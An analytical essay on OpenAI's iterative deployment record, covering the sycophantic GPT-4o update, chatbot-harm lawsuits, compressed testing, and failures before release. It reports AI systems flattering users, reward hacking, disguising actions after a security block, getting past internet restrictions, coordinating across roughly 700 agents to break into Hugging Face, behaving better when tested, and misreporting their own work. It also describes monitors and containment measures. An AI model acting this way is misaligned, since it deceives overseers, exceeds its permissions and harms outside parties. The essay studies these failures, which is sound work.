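So far, developers have mostly caught AI systems misbehaving in clumsy ways, which supports OpenAI's view for now. The study by OpenAI and Apollo Research gives reason for doubt, because its models already behaved differently when they identified a situation as a test. They were nowhere near planning a takeover, but even without such a plan, a system can look better behaved in tests than it is.

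Misuse is easier to learn from than loss of control. A new scam usually resembles older ones, since the swindler still has to deceive someone and collect the money. But even for less extreme failures, past experience is not enough when AI begins to do new things. Altman told Anderson that agents, which can act for their users on the internet, brought "a whole big category of new things" for OpenAI to learn. He saw agents as the next stage of a continuous process, but he didn't think experience with chatbots had fully prepared the company for them.

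### Is there time to adapt?

Altman's example of people adapting is online shopping. He told Anderson that he used to refuse to put his credit card number on the internet because his parents had convinced him that someone would steal it. Companies then built systems to prevent fraud, and people became comfortable paying online. He expects people to be slow to trust AI agents too.

People had time to adapt to online fraud because banks could refund victims and the dangers changed fairly slowly. They may have less time to adapt to AI. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that AI might one day do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month, that progress would keep accelerating, and that people could adapt to almost anything. He may be right that people can eventually adapt, but a school that changes its exams once a year can't respond to three new kinds of cheating that appear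 between one exam and the next.

The researcher who defended continuity thought there would be useful gaps between levels of danger. He cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI, of the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. He took this length to be quadrupling every year. At that rate, models would take about two years to go from tasks that take a person a working day to tasks that take a working month (20 times as long). The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months, which would shorten the gap to about a year and a half.

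That may be long enough for a company to write new tests, but it is very little time to pass a law and train people to enforce it. Christiano, who defends learning from experiments, also expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable in years rather than decades, and possibly in months.

Yudkowsky's essay on irretrievability makes a similar point with the German invasion of France in 1940. France had used what it learned in the First World War to build the Maginot Line, a series of forts along much of its border. France expected the Ardennes forest to delay an attack by at least three days, and probably a week, long enough for its troops to arrive. The Germans got through too quickly for that. Their army crossed the border one unit after another, but France had no time to build new defences after seeing the first.

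OpenAI has more control over its timetable than France had. It can wait longer between releases, and it has sometimes done so. In April 2022 it released DALL·E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions, first to a limited group of researchers and artists. Altman said this would help OpenAI reduce the harms and give people "some time to adapt", and that he hoped to launch it as a product that summer. But a delay by one company gives people less time to adapt if its competitors release similar models anyway.

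### Do developers apply the lessons?

OpenAI can correct some mistakes quickly. It launched its Sora video app on 30 September 2025, and within four days Altman announced in *Sora update #1* that copyright owners would get more control over how people used their characters. He wrote that with a product in public use, OpenAI could "do more than just theorize". Copyright owners could see what had happened, knew whom to complain to, and had lawyers. They also asked for a change that OpenAI could make without giving up the product.

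Christiano thinks trial and error is most likely to fail when the lesson would require a company to delay or abandon a product that customers like. Engineers usually fix a fault because their product doesn't work until they do. But he expects that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so "reality won't 'force us'" to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not much harder for scientists.

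Several people discussing Barak's post thought this was already happening. One wrote that people could see the failures growing but were patching them one at a time without fixing the underlying problem. Another wanted developers to get the failure rate on current safety tests close to zero before building more capable systems. A third warned that researchers who focus on lowering the rate will mistake a lower number for progress, as Wentworth's software executive did.

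A strict rule of near-zero failures would stop many useful systems because of harmless errors, such as a chatbot refusing to answer an innocent question. Under a narrower rule, developers who found that a model had hidden its actions from them would not train a more capable one until they understood why, even if further training had made the behaviour disappear from the tests. They would give up some early revenue by waiting.

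Mowshowitz doubts that companies will keep such precautions under competition. He argues that even if OpenAI designs an agent to ask a person for approval, customers will want to remove that step once the person no longer adds anything useful. Each removal could work well and seem minor, so people might lose control without any failure large enough to make them stop. The alignment researcher who defended continuity also allowed that people might explain their failures away. In that case, he wrote, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all", rather than missed its only shot.

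## How well has OpenAI learned from its public releases?

OpenAI has sold access to its language models since 2020, so iterative deployment now has a track record. Each release can be judged by what feedback the company received, how quickly it arrived, what OpenAI fixed, and what nobody could repair. The misuse OpenAI found on GPT-3 was an easy case because monitoring exposed the spammers and OpenAI could cut off their access. Harder cases came once hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, many of them for personal advice.

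### The sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model single-mindedly pursues human approval, often with flattery that makes an answer look better without improving it. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said little more than that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the second and compared it to a good report on a software outage (Willison, 2025).

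That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company updates GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. During training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. These scores, called reward signals, are used to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so the weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

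For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

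| Check before launch | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | Nothing about sycophancy, which no launch test measured |
| Hands-on testing by the company's experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

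OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. A few people were uneasy about the update, but the company launched it because the numbers from users were favourable. It later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early signals that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

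Here the startup method worked at close to its best speed. Users complained loudly, OpenAI noticed within three days, and it had an earlier version to restore. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Restoring the earlier version couldn't undo what users had already done as a result, such as quitting a job or ending a friendship, and nobody knows how often that happened.

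OpenAI also changed its procedures. It promised to block launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or personality flaws, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an extra trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes are better than just repairing one model because they apply to later models too. Outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI has kept the first promise, since they rarely hear about blocked launches.

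The episode weakens the case that user feedback makes AI safer. OpenAI had collected feedback from users twice before the launch, in the training signal and in the A/B test, and the feedback was misleading both times. The people who had noticed the fault were employees using their own judgement.

### How approval hides harm

Someone rates an answer when they read it, but may not find out for months whether it was good. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT about his plan to put his savings into a restaurant. One version of the model produces an answer about his lack of experience and rent that is too high, while another produces praise for his courage. He is more likely to give the praise a thumbs-up, and if the restaurant fails a year later, he won't search for the old conversation and change his rating. His wife, who would lose her savings too, can't rate the answer at all.

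Averages also hide harm when it affects few people. Suppose OpenAI tests a new version on 10,000 people and the share who like their answers rises from 70% to 73%, a gain of 300 people. If 15 of the 10,000 are in a mental health crisis, and all 15 go from liking the answers to disliking them, that would only reduce the gain from 3 percentage points to 2.85. They may not even dislike the new version, because someone who is in despair or delusional may be grateful to anyone who agrees with them.

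This problem is worse in training than in an ordinary A/B test. The founders in the hairdressing example designed both of the booking pages they compared, so they knew how the pages differed. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including tricks no engineer thought of. If flattery reliably earns a thumbs-up, training will produce more flattery, even if no one at the company wants it. Wentworth's software executive had the same problem with his dashboard.

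After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with the man and his restaurant, if someone asked him again after it failed. It would help less with people who come to depend on ChatGPT, since they can stay satisfied for a long time. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) quotes a remark by Altman, taken from a court complaint, about young people who say they can't make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything. He added, "That feels really bad to me."

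OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process. It also said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Some of those people were already in danger. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside critique, cites accounts of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions and argues that the April update made an existing pattern much worse.

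### Deaths and lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from talking to them. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

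In a court filing that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he used it.

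Both sides may be describing the same conversations accurately. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between, and a boy with a long history of suicidal thoughts may be the person those answers harm most. The court has to decide whether the answers caused his death.

He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so whatever went wrong in his conversations happened with the earlier GPT-4o, which is roughly the version OpenAI restored when it rolled the update back. The problem also took much longer to surface. Users had exposed the flattery within days because it was funny and easy to post online, but a teenager hiding his plans has good reason not to complain, and his parents had not seen the conversations. They sued four and a half months after his death.

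On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post on the safeguards it wanted to improve. It admitted that these safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might recommend a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that its training should have prevented. This problem won't show up in a short trial or a safety test made up of single questions.

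Other families also sued, and in November 2025 lawyers from two organisations asked California's courts to coordinate eight cases, including Raine. In their petition, they blamed ChatGPT's design: its memory for intimate details, its imitation of human empathy, its agreement with users' emotions and its constant availability. One of the dead, Zane Shamblin, was 23 when he died in July 2025, three months after the rollback. On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined 12 cases and paused them until a judge could take charge. OpenAI had supported the request to coordinate the cases, but the Raines had opposed it.

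One of those 12 cases attacks iterative deployment directly. Cedric Lacey is suing over the death of his son Amaurie. His lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project say the complaint condemns OpenAI for making a business out of putting powerful products in people's hands first and "learning from what happens". OpenAI could truthfully reply that it tests models before release and that no test can anticipate every conversation. But the families object because this left the company relying on its customers to help find the remaining faults, and most of them didn't know they had this role.

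Some of the alleged harm fell on people who weren't talking to ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate and hers have sued, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the son's case continue alongside the mother's case in state court. The judge decided only that the two cases were different enough for both to proceed, and didn't rule on whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

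By July 2026 the California proceeding had about two dozen cases. Lawyers told the judge there might soon be 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026) shows. In OpenAI's theory, institutions such as courts adapt to each system before the next one arrives. But between the Raines' filing and the end of September 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, while the court was still organising the case about GPT-4o.

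### How many people, and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, the 15 in 10,000 from the example above, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week.

The figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT made 1.2 million people suicidal, since many people think about suicide without using a chatbot, and some will mention it to a machine because they find that easier than telling a person. ChatGPT may well have helped some of them through a crisis, but the court record leaves out any lives it saved because those cases don't lead to lawsuits. OpenAI also warned that conversations about suicide are rare and hard to detect, so its estimate could change.

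The estimate supports OpenAI's view that it can learn from use, since no laboratory could have produced it. But OpenAI published it almost three years after ChatGPT's launch and two months after the Raines sued. OpenAI could have started counting such conversations much earlier, because people in crisis were always likely to be among its users. It had already discussed the risk that people would come to rely on the model emotionally in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o.

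In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls and reminders to take a break, and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. More than 170 mental health clinicians helped it write and assess better responses. On a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. It also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Those tests had not included it before the April update.

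If these figures are right, the share of bad answers fell from 23% to 9%, a large improvement for a few months' work. OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations should be lower. But even if ChatGPT gave bad answers to only 1% of the people who show signs of suicidal planning, that would be about 12,000 people every week.

OpenAI was slower to withdraw GPT-4o itself. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI finally removed it from the consumer version on 13 February 2026. Users' attachment to the model, which a founder would normally welcome, was partly a symptom of the problem and made the model harder to withdraw.

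Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died on about 12 February 2026, a day before that withdrawal. Her parents sued in October. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for her to stop taking her medication within weeks and sometimes encouraged her not to tell her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was an older version no longer available. That response addresses concerns about future patients, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI was still offering the model in January 2026, five months after the Raines sued over it.

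The newer models may not have solved the problem either. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegations that, 23 days before his death, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life and OpenAI alerted nobody. These allegations have not been tested in court, but if they are true, OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o fixed only part of the problem.

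State governments are making broader claims. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated cases on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products are safe, and of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models share human values. OpenAI replied that it has protections for young people that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

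OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections and parental controls. The advocacy organisation Common Sense Media tested it with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In a quarter of those cases, ChatGPT offered no hotline, professional or other source of help. Oregon cites this result in the lawsuit it filed on 17 November, in which it seeks at least $2.035 billion. The testers chose their own prompts, so 25% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails teenagers in a crisis. It is still a poor result for a version OpenAI built for young people and launched a year after the Raines sued.

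OpenAI has learned a good deal from these cases, and later users are probably safer as a result. A software company would count that as success. But if the families are right, some of the failures OpenAI learned from contributed to deaths, which later improvements can't undo.

### Less time to test

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o and that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic dangers. The staff squeezed those tests into a single week. One of the newspaper's unnamed sources said the company had sent out invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and thought OpenAI had failed at its own process.

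OpenAI responded that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that they had completed all the tests, but that doing so in a week was not the best way to work and the company was rethinking its approach. GPT-4o was one of the first models to go through the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published five months earlier.

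Several of the lawsuits connect this haste with the deaths. Lacey's complaint, for instance, alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market and bypassed meaningful safety testing. The connection is weaker than it looks, because the tests in the Post's story were for dangers such as help with weapons, and another month of them would probably not have shown how GPT-4o affects a lonely teenager over several months. The story is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because setting a launch date before testing begins makes it harder for anyone to act on a bad result.

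The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its test periods further. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. By 2025, according to people familiar with the process, staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to run their tests, and some testers of its new model, o3, had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests.

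OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If an expert needs a month to ask a model 5,000 questions and judge the answers, a computer may do it in an afternoon, and may do it just as well. But a computer can only repeat tests that someone has already thought of. If GPT-4's testers needed two months to discover a danger because they had to work out where to look, automation wouldn't have saved much of that time.

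The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often tested an earlier copy of a model, then changed the model before release. A former employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the copies it tested were basically identical to the final versions. About two weeks later, it launched the sycophantic update, which combined several changes that had each looked harmless but together produced a serious fault. OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

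More time would not have prevented that launch, since the testers had already noticed something odd and the company overruled them. A long test doesn't guarantee a safe model either. But a short test makes OpenAI depend more on what it can learn after release, which is reasonable for faults like clumsy wording but not for harms like suicide. Competition also encourages short tests. If a rival is about to launch, the disadvantage of testing for another month is obvious, while the faults it would have found remain hypothetical.

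### A release nobody can recall

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The smaller one can run on a good laptop. As with GPT-2, OpenAI can't monitor the copies people download, and a user can train a copy further to remove its refusals. OpenAI therefore learns of a problem only if outsiders report it, and can fix it only in later models.

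OpenAI did much more of its testing in advance. Altman postponed the release in July for extra safety tests, explaining that once the weights were out, the company couldn't pull them back. During training, OpenAI had filtered out some harmful material about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It then assumed that a determined attacker would get past the remaining safeguards.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers simulated an attacker by training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they let it browse the web and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to break into practice systems. The altered model still did less well than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below High under the Preparedness Framework.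 It was slightly better at some biology tasks than open-weight models that other developers had already published, but it didn't advance far beyond them. Outside experts reviewed the plan, and OpenAI adopted some of their suggestions.

This is almost the reverse of shipping a product and fixing it later. Before releasing the model, OpenAI asked what the worst user could do with it, and made the release depend on the answer. Four months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models for biological misuse, but had done so only in a limited way and with an older model. OpenAI had mostly put off this work while it thought it could correct mistakes after release, and did it when it knew that it could not.

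The method still has gaps. It measures what OpenAI's researchers could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, and other people have since had more than a year to find better techniques or combine the model with new tools. The comparison with rival models can also mislead. If ten developers publish models in turn, each only 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, the last will be about 63% more dangerous than the model they started from (1.05^10), even though each developer could call its own contribution small.

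The worst-case tests also covered biology and hacking but not the harms in the lawsuits. Someone in despair can talk to gpt-oss for months on a private computer without any of the protections, such as parental controls, that OpenAI added to ChatGPT that autumn. OpenAI did invite the public to look for new faults in gpt-oss-20b, with a $500,000 prize fund. It can use the findings to improve its next open model, but copies already downloaded will keep the faults.

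## What happened when failures came before release?

In its safety philosophy, OpenAI treats release as the point when a model starts to affect the outside world. That was true of GPT-2, which could only write text for whoever was using it. A model that can run programs and connect to other computers may do damage earlier, while OpenAI is still training or testing it. At that stage it has no customers to complain, and the people it could harm don't know it exists.

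A model can be riskier during testing than after release. OpenAI explained in an August 2026 technical report that it tests how well a model can break into computers by running it without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. A model that refused the task would reveal little about its ability. OpenAI then uses the results to decide which safeguards the model needs before release, so the model is least protected when the company knows least about it. This adds a risk that ordinary product tests don't have, because a model can look for a way out of its test environment.

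OpenAI's rules left much of the period before release uncovered. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, meaning those that could open up entirely new routes to severe harm. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI had never given a model that rating. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but it covers models in internal use only "in some cases".

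### A model that kept trying

OpenAI described one failure that came before release in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It had built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use and monitored the model.

Earlier models usually stopped at a barrier and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it had to improve a method for training a small language model and post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions were to post on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour getting past its internet restrictions. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private answers to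 a problem. When a security check blocked it, it disguised its actions and told the user so.

OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained them to do this better. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step may look acceptable even when together they lead to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

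OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

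OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". This fits the doctrine, since OpenAI learned something from use that its tests had missed. It also caught the problem before it caused serious harm, unlike some of GPT-4o's failures. But this worked almost entirely because deployment was limited. OpenAI knew who was using the model, could examine what it had done, and could cut off access without the kind of customer protest that brought GPT-4o back.

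Suppose a model misbehaves seriously in one session out of 1,000. If 50 employees each start ten sessions a week, this will happen three times in six weeks on average, with a 95% chance of it happening at least once. If the public starts a million sessions a day with the same model, it will happen about 1,000 times on the first day. The company can learn much the same thing from the small trial, with far fewer accidents. As with drug trials, much rarer faults may still appear only in wide use.

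However, limiting the number of users didn't limit where the model could act. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. This did no harm because the idea was useful, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous one either. Society also had no chance to adapt gradually, because the public heard about these failures only after OpenAI had responded to them.

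### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and data. In early July, OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each working on a task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

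METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had set up a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained extensive access to Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

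Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how answers were found.

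Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. OpenAI had known about it for a decade. One of its early examples was a program in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The later failure resembled this earlier, harmless one, as the doctrine expects. But OpenAI had not learned from the boat game that hundreds of agents might cooperate to cheat, or that they would attack another company to do it. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that complex cheating had become more common and that the training had reinforced it.

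OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report show that people had noticed parts of the problem well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
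| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the ExploitGym test | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocked out an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
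| 19–20 July | An alert led investigators to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June decision, when the failure was already visible and the people looking at it could have stopped the test. OpenAI repaired its systems after the outage in July, but the leaders of the response did not understand what the message board meant and treated a change in the models' behaviour as an ordinary security fault. Agents built a new board the day after testing resumed.

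OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have made a large difference. In later experiments, ChatGPT's instructions and the software around the model reduced its tendency to attack outside systems, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it had since improved that monitor using what it knew about the attack. Still, the company had learned how to make agents safer in its products but hadn't applied enough of that knowledge to its own tests.

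METR's outside investigation covered only part of this history. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), these were 7 to 13 July, though METR's report also briefly discusses the days before. The investigation did not cover the incidents during training or OpenAI's plans for repairs. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged worrying that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. The account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent them.

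OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened. In Bostrom's terms it was endurable, since Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials and continue. But OpenAI had not limited the damage by design. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, for reasons METR could not establish, and OpenAI discovered its role a week later.

### Two pauses and a cancelled launch

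OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the part of training driven by scores, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them with simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

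Under a new rule, OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity after a sufficiently serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If the alert of 27 June had counted as that serious, the staff on call would have had to rule out a problem before letting the test continue. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. According to OpenAI's *Safety* news page, the company introduced Control Room in November to track and stop AI workloads.

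On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, first to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to The Free Press Journal, and Axios reported that OpenAI would reserve the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI had also released GPT-2 in stages, but this time it could still withdraw the model.

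The stronger controls inside the company failed within weeks. In September, another internal research model briefly got limited internet access because of a mistake in the system's settings. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for a second time. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October after cutting it off from the internet. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

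Each pause followed an escape. OpenAI responded faster in September than in July, and the second escape was much smaller. But if the company needs an escape to discover each weakness, its method works only while the escapes stay small. Deliberate searches for weaknesses, like those by METR and Redwood, are a safer way to get the same information.

OpenAI's decision in late September to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that its approach had changed, because the company acted on internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Mowshowitz quotes her account in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and praises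 OpenAI for being open about the decision. OpenAI said the model wasn't involved in the September pause.

OpenAI released the sycophantic update in April 2025 despite its testers' unease, so cancelling a flagship model over its behaviour marked a change. But Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. That is reasonable, since an assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety problem. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

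### Proof before training

According to The Free Press Journal, Altman wrote on 14 September that earlier safety policies, including the Preparedness Framework, had focused mainly on deploying finished models. He wanted the industry to pay more attention to how developers train and test models. This fairly described OpenAI's practice, though its framework already required safeguards during the development of Critical models. Altman added that by "pacing" he did not mean stopping, and that no competitive pressure should justify recklessness.

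His main example of a new tool was the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is safe enough to proceed. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman went further and argued that OpenAI should not train or deploy any model without a credible safety case.

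A company writing a safety case has to explain beforehand why the known dangers are under control, rather than launching to find out what is wrong, as a startup founder might. Someone else can then look for gaps in the argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for writing safety cases that OpenAI published on 29 September. The guidelines rely on alignment training to make forbidden actions less likely, containment to keep a model from reaching outside systems, and monitoring so that people can intervene.

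Several of the guidelines address what went wrong in July. Under them, developers should clean up faulty tasks, penalise attempts to hack the test, store records where agents can't alter them, and have the system pause dangerous runs automatically. They should also track how often a model recognises a test and set a level at which they stop. These last two steps address a problem OpenAI and Apollo Research had found a year earlier, that models behaved better when they thought they were being tested.

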